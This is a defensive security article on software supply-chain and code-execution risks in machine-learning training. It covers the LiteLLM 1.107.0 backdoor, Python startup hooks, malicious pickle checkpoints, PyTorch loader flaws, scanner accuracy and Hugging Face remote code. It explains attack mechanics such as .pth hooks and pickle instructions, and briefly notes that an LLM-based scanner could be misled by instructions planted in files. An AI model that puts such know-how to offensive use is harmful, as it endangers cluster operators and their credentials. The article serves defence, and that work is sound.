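Attackers who had already put a startup hook in LiteLLM in March were not necessarily involved in the second attack on the library, but it used the same weakness. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that all seven wheels of release 1.107.0 placed three files in `site-packages`:

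| File | Size | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| `cook.pth` | 12 bytes | Contained the line `import cook`, so that every Python start loaded the next file |
| `cook.py` | 22,252 bytes | Collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, build secrets, AI tool tokens, browser passwords and the model providers' keys in LiteLLM's database, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's |
| `sitecustomize.py` | 25,509 bytes | Started a background process that, every hour, read a server address from a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran code from that server |

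The two startup paths worked independently, so deleting `cook.pth` alone would have left the backdoor running. Ankura (2026) reports that the backdoor ran on Linux and macOS, and that researchers saw only test values in the GitHub file before GitHub removed it. If the file had stayed up, the backdoor would have checked it about 720 times during a 30-day training run, and the attacker could have sent code to the job at any check.

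The release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The project's Docker Hub tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to malicious images from 11:46 to 14:20. The same tags became unavailable on GitHub's registry at 13:51, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*.

The security company Wiz estimated that PyPI served about 49,000 downloads of the release. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* says the figure comes from ClickPy, a public database of PyPI downloads. That is roughly 480 downloads a minute, or about a fifth of LiteLLM's usual rate if the library gets 23 million downloads a week, as Socket, another security company, says. In March the share was nearly half. It may have fallen because more users have pinned their versions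 since then, but the two estimates use different data.

Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours, to find out which AI models they could use. Martin (2026) wrote on 26 October in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

A waiting period for new releases would have protected users from the malicious code in LiteLLM. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company whose package service holds new releases for three days, found no victims among its users.

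### How LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the release

LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes, which included signed container images and Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that lets a build service prove its identity without a stored password. The attacker got past these controls by taking over the pipeline. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the sequence:

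1. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but did not revoke the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The token gave full control of every repository.
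3. The attacker added build jobs to internal repositories and used them to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source from a different repository. The pipeline's reviewers had not approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed it anyway.
5. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release bug fixes faster.

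The other repository was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen. Its `pyproject.toml`, the file with the build instructions, had an extra line, `data = "cook"`, that made the build tool copy a folder of that name into the wheel. Singh found neither the line nor the folder in any public commit of the real repository, so reviewing the source would not have revealed this attack either.

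The pipeline then signed what it had built, as usual. The signatures were genuine, so an admission check that trusted LiteLLM's signing identity would probably have accepted the malicious image. But the image's build records named the repository with the hyphen, according to Help Net Security, so a policy that compared the recorded source with the expected one could have rejected it.

Startup hooks make cleanup harder because even checking for the bad version with `pip show litellm` starts Python, which runs the malware again. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM advises deleting the files from the shell, stopping the background process and preferably rebuilding the environment. Deleting a training container does most of this, but if the job installed LiteLLM in a shared conda environment or a home directory, the hooks remain there and will run in the next job.

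A cluster can look for new hooks before they run. Unpacking a wheel doesn't trigger them, so if pip installs only wheels, a shell script can inspect `site-packages` after pip finishes and before Python starts again. It should stop the job if it finds a `sitecustomize`, a `usercustomize` or a `.pth` file with an import line that isn't on a list from the signed image. An attacker can still put the code in an ordinary module and wait for the program to import it.

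Less than a month later, attackers hijacked the PyPI package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 appeared on 17 November 2026 and ran a credential stealer every time Python started. The stealer targeted secrets for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build service. The package gets about 190,000 downloads a month, which would mean around 200 downloads during the exposure window of roughly 45 minutes.

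### PEP 829 and `.start` files

Python's developers had already begun to change `.pth` files by then. In *PEP 829* (2026), Warsaw proposed separating their two functions. (A PEP is a formal proposal to change Python.) The Steering Council, the elected group that rules on such proposals, accepted it on 24 April 2026 for Python 3.15, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*

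Under the new scheme, `.pth` files only add directories to the import path. A package that needs to run code at startup installs a `.start` file with lines such as `acme.setup:configure`, which name a function in a module. Python adds all the directories from the `.pth` files before it calls the functions.

Import lines in `.pth` files will continue to work for three years, unless a `.start` file with the same base name exists. In that case Python will ignore them, so a package can support both old and new versions of Python. Python will warn about the remaining import lines only when a user asks for verbose output. After that period, it will ignore all import lines. A participant in the *PEP 829* discussion describes a plan to ignore them silently for two more years before warnings begin.

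The Steering Council wrote in its acceptance of *PEP 829* that the change narrows one route, and asked Warsaw to state that the overall threat of an installed package running code at startup is unchanged. In its view, the change helps because a person or scanner can read the name of the function a package will run, whereas a `.pth` file could contain an opaque string of code.

For example, the `cook.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.107.0 would still work in Python 3.15. After the deprecation period ends, an attacker could replace it with a `.start` file that names a function in `cook.py`. PEP 829 would also have made only a small difference to readability here, because `cook.pth` contained only `import cook` and the attacker had hidden the real code in the module. PEP 829 doesn't affect `sitecustomize.py`.

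The larger benefit of the new process may come later, if Python applies a policy to the list of startup functions before calling any of them. Warsaw designed the process to allow this but left the policy to a future proposal. For now, administrators can stop startup hooks only by turning off `site` altogether, which also turns off useful hooks. Coverage.py, for example, uses a `.pth` file to measure which lines of code run in child processes.

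### Isolation switches

Python has five switches that remove some of these sources of code. The table applies them to the cases above.

| Switches | `einops.py` beside the program | Module in a `PYTHONPATH` directory | Package in the user's `.local` | LiteLLM's hooks in system `site-packages` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loads | Loads | Loads | Run |
| `-E` | Loads | Blocked | Loads | Run |
| `-s` | Loads | Loads | Blocked | Run |
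| `-P` | Blocked | Loads | Loads | Run |
| `-I` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Run |
| `-S` | Loads | Loads | Blocked | Blocked |
| `-I -S` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

`-E` makes Python ignore its own environment variables. This breaks the example job, which finds its shared modules through `PYTHONPATH`. It also disables `PYTHONHASHSEED`, which some teams set to make runs reproducible. Without a fixed hash seed, processes can iterate over the same set of strings in different orders, so two workers that build a vocabulary from a set could assign different numbers to the same word.

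Python's `-s` option leaves out the user's `site-packages` directory and `usercustomize`. It would have prevented the conflicts that Aalborg University described. But pip often installs packages in that directory when a container doesn't run as root, and a job run with `-s` wouldn't find them.

Python's `-P` option, available since version 3.11, keeps the program's directory off the import path. This breaks research code in which `train.py` imports `model.py` from the same folder, as it often does. Adding the folder to `PYTHONPATH` restores the import, but it also lets an `einops.py` in that folder replace the installed library again. A better fix is to build the team's code into a wheel and install it in `site-packages`. From there it can't replace standard modules, and it can't replace `einops` either if the wheel contains only the team's own package name.

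`-I` (isolated mode) combines `-E`, `-s` and `-P`, so it breaks everything they break. It still loads `site`, so LiteLLM's hooks would have run.

`-S` stops Python from loading `site` at startup. According to the Python documentation for *site*, this disables the import lines in `.pth` files and the functions in `.start` files. It also keeps `site-packages` off the import path, so `import torch` fails. Editable installs, which let developers work on a package's source in place, stop working because they depend on `.pth` files. A script that ends with `exit()` crashes because `site` defines that function.

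A sensitive job can still use `-I -S` with a small starter program from the signed image. The starter appends the image's `site-packages` to the import path and then loads the training code. Appending a directory this way doesn't process its `.pth` or `.start` files. Packages that rely on those files will need individual fixes, so this suits a long production run better than daily research. The starter can't protect the job from a malicious module that the training code imports, or from the linker variables.

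### Child processes

A training job starts many Python processes, and the switches on the first one don't necessarily apply to the rest. Python's `multiprocessing` module, which PyTorch uses for data loading, passes them to the processes it starts. A program that starts another copy of Python with its own command has to add the switches itself.

PyTorch's launcher, `torchrun`, starts one worker per GPU but does not pass them Python's isolation switches, such as `-I`. If the example job runs the launcher with `-I` on 64 nodes with eight GPUs each, the 64 launcher processes run in isolated mode, but the 512 workers that hold the model do not. To isolate the workers too, the start script can use the launcher's `--no-python` option and specify their full command, including the switches.

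Environment variables pass to child processes more reliably than command-line switches do. `PYTHONNOUSERSITE` has the same effect as `-s`, and `PYTHONSAFEPATH` the same as `-P`, but `-E`, `-I` and `-S` have no equivalent variables. Python ignores `PYTHONPATH` when started with `-E` but leaves it in the environment, so a child process started without the switch will use it. The program that starts the job should therefore remove `PYTHONPATH`, `PYTHONHOME` and any unapproved linker variables from the environment before it first starts Python.

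## Checkpoints and other pickled files

Python's isolation switches control where it looks for modules. They don't affect the example job's next step, in which the training program resumes from a checkpoint in object storage. A checkpoint in pickle format contains instructions that Python carries out while it loads the file.

### How a pickle file runs

Pickle stores a Python object as a small program that rebuilds it, because objects can refer to one another and their classes can have special rules for saving and restoring them. The loader runs the program's instructions in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions build ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but some import a class or function by name, and others call it.

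Python documentation's *pickle* includes a harmless example that prints a greeting. It has six instructions:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and finds its function `system` | `os.system` |
| MARK | Adds a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| STRING | Adds the text `echo hello world` | `os.system`, marker, text |
| TUPLE | Packs everything above the marker into a group of arguments | `os.system`, arguments |
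| REDUCE | Calls the function with the arguments | 0 |
| STOP | Returns the top item to the program | Empty |

`os.system` passes a command to the shell, so the greeting appears when the loader runs the fifth instruction. The loader then returns 0, the command's exit status, as if that were the saved object.

When a program saves an object, the object's class can legitimately use this mechanism to supply a function and arguments that will recreate it, and pickle writes the function's name into the file. But somebody who writes the file by hand can name any function the loader can import. Importing a module also runs its code, so just naming a module in `/shared/lm/lib` can run a colleague's file.

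PyTorch can't simply drop the REDUCE instruction, because its own checkpoints depend on it. For each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), the file names a PyTorch function that rebuilds tensors, and REDUCE calls that function.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` writes a ZIP archive with the pickle in a file named `data.pkl` and the tensor values in separate files. An attacker can therefore replace `data.pkl`, a tiny part of a large checkpoint, and leave every weight unchanged. The attacker's code runs inside `torch.load`, before the training program can check or use the tensors.

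Investigators can inspect a suspicious file by extracting `data.pkl` and listing its instructions with the disassembler described in the Python documentation page *pickletools*. The similar command `python -m pickle` is unsuitable because it loads the file.

### Who can run code in a resuming job

Anyone who can write to the checkpoint bucket can run code in every job that resumes from it, with that job's credentials. As with shared filesystems, the bucket's files are among those from which the job loads code.

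A compromised checkpoint is also hard to get rid of, because the job that loads it writes the next one, and the malicious code can add itself to every later checkpoint. If the team discovers the attack after three days, it may have to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and repeat three days of training, which takes 36,864 GPU-hours on 512 GPUs. Extracting the weights from a newer checkpoint would save that time, but the attacker may have changed the weights too.

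Other files can contain pickles without looking like it. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traced how NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo load models, and found 22 routes that end in unpickling. Many of them first unpack an archive or decompress a file. Compiled-kernel caches can also hold pickled entries.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `weights_only` option replaces the ordinary pickle loader with a restricted one that accepts only names on an allowlist and can't import anything while it loads. It would reject the example above at the first instruction, because `os.system` isn't on the list. The original change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, allowed tensors and a few simple types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and left the option off by default.

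PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, turned on the `weights_only` option of `torch.load` by default. According to mikaylagawarecki's announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, a dictionary of ordinary tensors, the recommended way to save a model, should load as before. A checkpoint that contains a whole model object will fail to load, and one with NumPy arrays or customized tensor types needs additions to the allowlist.

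A program can make these additions permanently with `add_safe_globals`, or for one block of code with `safe_globals`. Each addition deserves a review because the loader may use values from the file to call an added function, or to create an object of an added class and set its contents.

When a load fails, the first of the two solutions listed in PyTorch's error message is to set `weights_only=False`. The message includes a warning that this can lead to arbitrary code execution and is only for trusted files. A researcher trying to restart a stopped run will probably consider files in the team's own bucket trusted.

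### Two flaws in the restricted loader

In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in a report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described the option as safe. Users who had turned it on as a precaution in an older version were still exposed.

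Zhou also received credit for a different flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes two missing checks. The loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to objects of other types, which could corrupt memory. It also didn't compare a tensor's declared size with the amount of data in the archive. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the memory corruption could lead to code execution. A stricter allowlist might not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on calling a forbidden function.

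The OSV record lists the affected package as `pytorch`, but people install PyTorch from PyPI as `torch`, so a vulnerability check that relied on this record alone would miss the installed package. A signed image with PyTorch 2.9 still has a valid signature, so the cluster needs a separate rule to retire it.

PyTorch acknowledges that the option may still allow memory corruption and doesn't prevent denial of service, for example by a file that exhausts the machine's memory. A file can also load without error and cause problems later. PyTorch gives the example of a tensor whose values the program uses as indices, which can make the program read or write outside the intended memory.

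### Libraries that load checkpoints for the user

Many teams never call `torch.load` themselves. PyTorch Lightning, a library that organizes training code, calls it for them in its `load_from_checkpoint` method. Rapid7 reports that in versions up to 2.6.0 this method didn't set `weights_only=True`, so a malicious checkpoint could run code (CVE-2026-31221).

The Trainer class in Hugging Face's Transformers library had a similar problem, CVE-2026-1839. When a job resumed, Trainer loaded a small file of random-number state, `rng_state.pth`, without setting the option. PyTorch 2.6 and later restrict the load by default, but on older versions the file could run code. Hugging Face fixed this in Transformers version 5.

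PyTorch's default protects libraries that omit the option, but not those that set it to `False`. Liu and colleagues report that NeMo, a toolkit for training language and speech models, sets it to `False`. They also told NVIDIA that NeMo's archives could carry malicious pickles through either Joblib or PyTorch. NVIDIA fixed the Joblib route but postponed the PyTorch fix for a year, saying "we are currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". The Keras team responded to the findings by patching its loader, while the TorchServe team considered the behaviour an intentional feature.

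A linter, which searches source code for known mistakes, can find some unsafe calls. Bandit's B614 check, for example, flags risky uses of `torch.load`. But teams usually run linters on their own repository, and these calls are inside installed libraries.

Administrators can override the libraries by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which makes every `torch.load` call use the restricted loader. They should also remove `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which turns the restriction off for any call that doesn't set it explicitly. Neither variable affects code that calls Python's pickle module directly.

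### Why training checkpoints still use pickle

Teams that publish a model often store the weights in safetensors, a format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file begins with a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers. The loading software copies them into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

A job that resumes training needs more than the weights. Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained with the widely used optimizer AdamW:

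- The weights use 2 bytes each, or 140 GB.
- The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, or 840 GB.

The checkpoint is 980 GB, and only a seventh of it is the model the team would publish. The job also needs its random-number state and its place in the training data, so that it doesn't repeat examples.

| Part of the checkpoint | Contents | Loads under the default allowlist? | Could the team avoid pickle? |
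|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tensors | Yes | Yes, with safetensors |
| Optimizer state | Tensors, step counts and nested settings | Usually | Yes, with safetensors for the tensors and JSON for the settings |
| Random-number state | A PyTorch tensor, Python integers and a NumPy array | The NumPy array needs additions | Yes, after converting the array |
| Data-loader state | Whatever the team's dataset code returns | Depends on the code | Only if the code returns simple values |
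| Distributed metadata | Python objects that record where each piece of each tensor is | No, because `torch.load` doesn't read it | Not without a different storage format |

The metadata in the last row comes from PyTorch's distributed checkpoint library. Large jobs divide each tensor among many GPUs, and the library lets every worker save its own pieces. A file named `.metadata` records where the pieces are, so the job can resume on a different number of GPUs.

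The source code of PyTorch releases around 2.6 opens the `.metadata` file with Python's ordinary `pickle.load`. An attacker could therefore run code through that file, even if a job loaded all its tensors safely and had `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`. The same releases load tensor pieces with the restricted loader, but other saved objects with `weights_only=False`. Administrators should check how their release handles both.

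People still use pickle mainly because it's convenient. A researcher can add an object to the checkpoint's dictionary with one line of code and get it back unchanged after a restart. Without pickle, somebody has to write and test code that converts the object to a storable format and back, and a mistake in restoring the optimizer state may damage a run without crashing it.

### How well scanners work

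Model hubs and some companies scan pickle files before anyone loads them. Most scanners list the functions a file imports and compare the names with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both.

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners: the open-source PickleScan and ModelScan, and the online services of Hugging Face and Protect AI, a security company. All four missed malicious files on 19 of the 22 loading routes. The team also found 133 functions in Python's standard library and three common packages that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them. Seven of nine malformed files made every scanner fail before it reached a verdict, so a cluster should reject a file when its scanner crashes.

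This study didn't measure how often scanners flag harmless files, but two others did. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, used 3,000 malicious files of their own design and 3,000 popular models from Hugging Face. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, used 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, and added their own scanner, also named DITTO. Both teams call their test collection PickleBench, but the collections are different.

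| Tool | Malicious files caught, ShadowPickle | Harmless files flagged, ShadowPickle | Malicious files caught, DITTO | Harmless files flagged, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0% | 0% | 100% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 0% | 0% | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 100% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 68.0% | 1.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelTracer | 89.4% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
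| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

PickleScan's results differ so much partly because the attacks differed, and probably also because the two teams interpreted its output differently. PickleScan reports unfamiliar imports separately from dangerous ones, and Qin and colleagues seem to have counted both as detections. Its perfect record on harmless files in the ShadowPickle study means little, because Pradhan and colleagues had chosen those files partly by checking that Hugging Face's scanners, including its version of PickleScan, hadn't flagged them.

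The percentages in the DITTO columns include only files that each scanner could process, and ModelScan could process just 79.3% of the files. Fickling catches nearly all malicious files because it flags almost every file, so it is useless as a filter unless a team first extends its allowlist.

All the ShadowPickle attacks require the victim to install or download something besides the model. All 961 files that got past `weights_only` required the victim to first install an altered version of a module on PyTorch's allowlist. An attacker who can get that module installed can already run code on the machine, so this is mainly an argument for controlling packages. But it also shows that an allowlist of names depends on the installed code behind those names being genuine.

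DITTO follows a pickled file's instructions without performing the dangerous ones, extracts the steps that involve unfamiliar functions, and uses a language model to judge whether they look like ordinary model loading. This takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. At the rates in the table, a cluster that imported 50 harmless pickled models a week would get about 14 false alarms a week from PickleScan and about one every three weeks from DITTO.

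DITTO caught all 92 files in the test, but its true miss rate could still be about 3%, even if future attacks resemble the ones tested. Its detection rate also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 files. The language model also reads text that the attacker wrote, which might contain instructions meant to mislead it. Qin and colleagues tried one such file, and DITTO caught it.

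### Why denylists fail

Far more functions can run a command than the handful with obvious names. A library function that opens a file or runs a test may pass its input to one of those, and its name doesn't show this. Each package in the image and each new version adds more functions to check, so whoever maintains the denylist is always behind.

Adding more names to the list also causes false alarms, because legitimate models use some of the same functions. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, also uses it to rebuild part of the network. Hugging Face's scanner marked 21 of 8,859 recent files as unsafe, and Qin and colleagues found that all 21 were harmless.

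An allowlist errs on the side of safety because it rejects any function nobody has reviewed. This is a serious drawback for a public hub, which has to accept models from everyone. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which `weights_only` rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. A training team can use an allowlist much more easily because it writes its own checkpoints and knows what should be in them.

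The team should build its allowlist from a checkpoint made in a clean test run. PyTorch has a function that lists the names a checkpoint needs, but running it on the suspect file and approving the results would let the attacker choose what is allowed. The function can also miss types that the loader creates as it runs.

### Converting old checkpoints in an isolated job

For new runs, a team can write safetensors and JSON from the start. Old checkpoints and downloaded models may still need pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories and found pickled models in about 9.3% of them. A separate conversion job can load a pickled file once and save its tensors as safetensors.

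Operators should assume that the file will run code during conversion. The conversion job needs a fresh container with no credentials, no network access and no GPU from a sensitive job. It should have read access to the one input file and write access to one empty directory. Afterwards, a trusted program should copy out only the safetensors file, since malicious code could leave a pickle or a Python file in the directory. The program should also check that the tensor names and shapes match the model's design.

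This keeps the attacker's code away from the training job unless the code can break out of the container. It doesn't guarantee that the weights are correct, because code running in the converter can change them before the converter saves them. The team can detect such changes if it can get a hash of the correct weights from a reliable source.

### Separate write access for each run

Each run should have its own place in the bucket that no other job can write to. The data-cleaning job from the earlier example then could not alter the training run's checkpoints. Evaluation jobs only need read access, but anyone who uses them to load pickled checkpoints has to trust the training run as much as the evaluation code.

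A training run has to write its own checkpoints, so a compromised run can still infect later runs that load them. Write-once storage limits the damage by preventing the run from altering checkpoints it saved before the compromise. However, at 1 TB each, hourly checkpoints would fill 720 TB in a 30-day month, so teams usually keep only some of them. A separate identity should delete the rest, because a compromised run with delete permission could erase every clean copy.

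### Signing checkpoints

If a checkpoint is signed, a job can check that it hasn't changed before loading anything from it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models. The tool hashes the files in a model's directory, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The same approach works for a checkpoint, which is also a directory of files.

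Python's documentation suggests using HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key, to detect tampering with pickled data. The same key creates and verifies the checksum, so any job that can check a checkpoint can also forge one. With a public-key signature, jobs that resume from a checkpoint need only the public key, which can't be used to sign a forged one.

The team also has to decide where to keep the private key. If the training process has it, malicious code in that process can sign any file, and the signature protects only against other jobs. A separate signing service is better if it accepts only safetensors and JSON. It can then reject files that could run code, although it can't check whether the weights are good.

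Hashing a large checkpoint takes a noticeable amount of time:

time = size ÷ (speed per core × number of cores)

A recent server core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 GB per second. At that speed, a 1 TB checkpoint takes:

| Who hashes | Data per core | Time | GPU time lost on 512 waiting GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 1,000 GB | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 71 GPU-hours |
| One core on each of 64 nodes | 15.6 GB | 7.8 seconds | 1.1 GPU-hours |

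An older core that hashes 0.5 GB per second would need 33 minutes on its own. The checkpoint should therefore have a separate hash for each file, so that the nodes can share the work. These times assume storage can deliver the data fast enough. Hashing the data as it arrives avoids reading it twice.

The job should hash the same copy of a file that it will load. If it verifies a file in the bucket and then downloads it again, someone can replace the file in between. For `.metadata` and other small pickled files, the job can read the bytes into memory, check their hash, and pass those same bytes to the loader.

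An attacker with write access could also put back an old checkpoint whose signature is still valid, which would quietly undo days of training. Preventing this requires a signed manifest that includes the run's name and step number, and the job needs a record of the latest step stored where the attacker can't write.

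## Code shipped with downloaded models and datasets

The example job also downloads a model repository from Hugging Face's Hub, a public site where anyone can publish models and datasets. If the weights are in the safetensors format, loading them can't run code, but the repository may also contain Python files, which the job may import to build the model.

### Why some models come with Python files

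Running a model requires its weights and the code for the calculations that use them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models, contains this code for hundreds of model designs. If the library supports a model's design, the repository needs only the weights and `config.json`, a file of settings such as the number of layers.

Developers often release a new model design before the library supports it, so they upload the missing code with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository includes a file named `configuration_deepseek.py`. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* now lists `deepseek_v3`, the design R1 uses, as a built-in design, so a job with a recent version of the library should be able to load R1 without running the repository's files. Teams often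 keep running a repository's code after they no longer need it, because the old loading command still works.

### What happens when `trust_remote_code` is on

Transformers has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that permits it to run a repository's Python files. Loading a model with the usual function, `from_pretrained`, goes roughly like this:

1. The library downloads `config.json` and looks for a field named `auto_map`, which names a Python file and a class in it. In an example from Clay-Atlas (2024), a programming blog, the field tells the library to use the class `MistralBiForCausalLM` from `modeling_bimistral.py`.
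2. The library checks `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. If it is off, the library uses its own code for the design. If it has none, it asks the user for permission or stops with an error.
3. If the setting is on, the library downloads the file, along with any others in the repository that it imports. It copies them to a module cache, normally `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, in a folder named after the commit.
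4. The library checks that the packages these files import are present. If one is missing, the error message suggests a pip command. The researcher will probably add the package to the requirements file, so the model's author can influence what pip installs.
5. Python imports the file, which runs its top-level code with all the job's permissions, and the library builds the model from the class.

Hugging Face tells users to turn the setting on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions and found some developers who wrongly thought the setting only let the library load metadata, or that choosing a particular revision of a model also turned it on.

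Teams often put `trust_remote_code=True` in a shared loading function so that every model works. This allows code from any repository passed to the function to run, including one that only recently added Python files. If the example job does this, all 512 of its worker processes import whatever code was on the repository's `main` branch when their node downloaded it.

### Code in a second repository

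The `auto_map` field can also name a file in a different repository. Some versions of Transformers add such references automatically when a researcher loads a custom model, trains it further and saves the result. The new repository then has weights and settings but no Python, so a reviewer may wrongly conclude that loading the model doesn't run any custom code.

The `revision` setting selects a commit only in the first repository. Loading functions have a separate setting for the code. For example, the source of vLLM, a program for running language models, lists both `revision` and `code_revision`. A job that sets only `revision` gets fixed weights but the newest code from the second repository.

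Downloading the model to local disk doesn't solve this, because the copied `config.json` still names the second repository. The job will fetch the code from there when it loads the local copy.

### PyTorch Hub

PyTorch has its own function for loading models from GitHub, `torch.hub.load`, which takes the names of a repository and a model. It downloads an archive of the repository, normally from the main branch, and unpacks it in a cache. It then puts that directory at the front of the import path, imports a file named `hubconf.py` and calls the function that builds the model. While the directory is there, an `einops.py` in the repository could be imported instead of the installed library, like the colleague's notes in the earlier example.

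The consent setting, `trust_repo`, determines whether PyTorch goes ahead, prints a warning or prompts the user. Nobody can answer a prompt in an unattended job, so teams tend to set `trust_repo` to `True`. PyTorch records approved repositories by owner and name, so a user who approves one also approves its later commits.

A program can pin a repository by adding a commit hash to its name, but PyTorch by default accepts only the latest commit of a branch or tag. This restriction keeps out imposter commits from forks. It also means a pin can stop working when somebody pushes to the branch. A more reliable method is to check out the reviewed commit with git and call `torch.hub.load` with `source="local"`.

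### How many models include code

Siddiq and colleagues collected metadata for every model repository on five platforms. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or a Python file with one of the usual names, such as `hubconf.py` or a name beginning with `modeling_`. They included all of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer vision models with its own loading library.

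| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Of those, flagged by Bandit | Of those, flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% |

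The total is about 46,000 repositories, or 1.9%. This is only a rough guide to how many models need custom code, because a repository can keep a `modeling_` file that the library no longer needs, and the count includes some models more than once because OpenCSG copies repositories from other platforms. The percentage is also a poor guide to a particular team's exposure, since a team working with the newest models will encounter custom code more often than one using older designs.

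The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code that could run during loading. They narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that the entry points could reach. They scanned those files for risky coding patterns with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, and for known signs of malware with YARA.

Most of the findings are of little use for judging whether a model is safe. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions. More than 98% of CodeQL's alerts there came from a single rule about comparing secrets such as passwords. Many are probably false alarms, because language model code often compares "tokens", a word that can mean passwords but here means pieces of text. 83% of YARA's matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

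The tools also give conflicting results about which platforms are worse. The share of repositories that Bandit flagged was nearly five times as large on OpenCSG as on ModelScope, but Semgrep flagged over three times as many on ModelScope as on OpenCSG.

Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization on Hugging Face, mostly involving pickle, and 517 cases of code that passes text to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code. Bandit found 3,803 places where a model's code downloads something else from the Hub without fixing the revision. A job could pin such a model's code and still get different files each time it runs.

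The study didn't confirm that any repository was malicious. It can't show that the others are safe either, because these tools look for patterns and can miss code that a program downloads or builds as it runs. The researchers also tried PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners, which reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. Those scanners mainly examine serialized model files, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files in the same repository are safe. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning, and none isolated custom code while it ran.

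### Malicious models found in 2024 and 2026

An earlier study did find attacks. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) ran a detection system called MalHug for more than three months on a copy of the Hub inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug checked over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Some opened a remote connection for the attacker, and others stole browser passwords.

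MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,700, but it examined only pickled files, dataset scripts, and a Keras model format that can store code. It didn't examine the `modeling_` files that `trust_remote_code` runs, so the study gives no estimate of how often those are malicious.

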